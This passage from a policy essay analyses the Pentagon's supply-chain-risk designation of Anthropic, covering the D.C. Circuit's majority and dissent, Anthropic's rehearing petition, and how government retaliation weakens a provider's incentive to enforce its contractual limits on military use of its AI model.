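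This argument has some merit, because the department's tests of each new version can miss rare behaviour. If a new version wrongly refused one military request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts would have about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. But any company's model could have the same fault, including one from a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use", and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust this particular company.

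The argument about command doesn't depend on trust. Before the break, a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that the two exclusions had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the department call it in real time to request exceptions. Hegseth called this kind of control a "veto power" over military decisions.

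The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that a supplier's ability to withhold critical technology, or set conditions on access to it, creates a risk even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything. Wei and Shu (2026), who don't take a side in the dispute, similarly argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the mere possibility of withdrawal gives a supplier bargaining power once a military has built its work around one model.

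A commander waiting on the phone for a company's permission is a real problem, but it is a better reason to put definitions and exceptions in the contract than to have no exclusions at all. A clear ban on linking purchased records to Americans' names would rarely require a call during a battle. Wei and Shu's own remedy is for the state to keep its models replaceable, so that it can carry on if a supplier changes its policy or leaves. That would also have solved much of the department's problem without a designation, though the official who spoke to Axios admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because its competitors were behind on specialised government work.

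### The appeals court's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion in No. 26-1049, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the reasoning. The 2018 statute covers the risk that any person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that this list describes hostile acts.

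The majority disagreed. To "manipulate" something can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow. Anthropic controls how Claude behaves by training it, partly to prevent some uses. The judges accepted that its intentions were noble but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote switch. The majority answered that the company shapes every new version and that the department can't keep using an old one for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas also raised the possibility that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The statute requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, and the majority accepted that Hegseth preferred a clean break to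 examining every contractor's use of Claude.

On free speech, the court accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but it found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. This conflicts with Judge Lin's reading of largely the same events. Her view better explains the timing and language of the announcements, since Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology at length. The majority's view explains why the department kept negotiating, because a deal on the terms would have removed the department's objection. An official can have both motives, in which case the result depends heavily on how much a court defers to the stated one.

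The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute's narrower definition. Her ruling on the designation under that statute therefore still stands, but the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

### The dissent and Anthropic's replies

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same list of verbs and concluded that "manipulate" must have a meaning similar to the others, such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress meant to cover subversive acts carried out by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

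Henderson also wrote that, under the majority's definition, other contractors willing and able to enforce a restriction would become risks as soon as the department considered the restriction unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes this passage and warns that the decision undermines suppliers' freedom to set their own terms. Henderson wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

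Henderson's reading fits the wording better. If "manipulate" covers any skilful control of a product, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing to the list. But under her reading, the department couldn't use this tool against an honest supplier whose restrictions endangered an operation. It could still decline to buy from that supplier and require its contractors to use another model for department work. Using ordinary contracts to do this would be slower, but nobody would have to call the supplier a threat.

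Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. The majority had called any such error harmless because Anthropic received the department's materials on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration in June. That reasoning is hard on Anthropic, whose exclusion had already taken effect while it prepared its response.

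The full court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

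### What retaliation does to q

A provider that finds a breach will weigh the value of acting against what the customer might do in return. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million. If the loss were $2 billion, a 10 percent chance of similar retaliation would mean an expected loss of $200 million, as much as the agreement's maximum value. A provider that cared only about money would tolerate a great deal of misuse to avoid that risk.

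The customer can make the same calculation, and deterrence depends on what the customer expects. In the earlier example with good audits, the expected penalty was 1.8 with q at 1. If the agency thinks the provider will act on only half the breaches that an audit proves, the expected penalty falls to 0.9, which no longer deters the agency even though the audits are just as good.

Retaliation can also lower d by discouraging providers from asking questions. One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, whether Claude was used in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic told Axios that it had not discussed specific operations with the department, or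 with partners beyond routine technical matters. It later suggested to the appeals court that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the department that the company did not object to the use. Whatever the executive said, the department cited the question as a reason to call the company a risk. Other providers now have a reason not to ask customers how they use a model, even when they have no other way to find out.

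The majority's reasoning also creates a difficulty for providers with strong safeguards, because a company that trains its model to refuse banned searches, or runs its own filter on a classified network, is better able to "deny" a function than one that relies on a promise. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety software, which could fit the majority's definition if the department objected to how the company used it. The department has not designated OpenAI, and so far the two have not publicly disagreed about a refusal.

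The penalty F can also shrink. Hegseth required Anthropic to continue its service for up to six months, which gave the department time to find a replacement. An agency that keeps the service while it finds a new supplier loses little when the old one leaves. Wei and Shu recommend replaceable models for good military reasons, but such models reduce the penalty in the same way.

The evidence on q still comes from only one dispute, which began before anyone had alleged a breach. Anthropic held out despite the threats, so retaliation doesn't always work. The California injunction limited the damage, and the department lost a product it had praised. A judge might be more sympathetic to a provider that could prove that a banned search had taken place than to one that had only refused a clause, but might be less sympathetic if the provider had suspended a service in the middle of a war.

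A contract can make q depend less on the provider's courage. It can make suspension automatic when the jointly chosen inspector reports a breach, so that the provider makes no decision for the customer to punish. It can also let the provider put questions about use to the inspector, and forbid either side from treating a good-faith question as a breach. None of this would stop a government from using powers outside the contract, as Hegseth did. Congress could narrow those powers by requiring evidence of hostile intent before a designation. It could also write the exclusion into law, so that the department couldn't escape it by changing suppliers.
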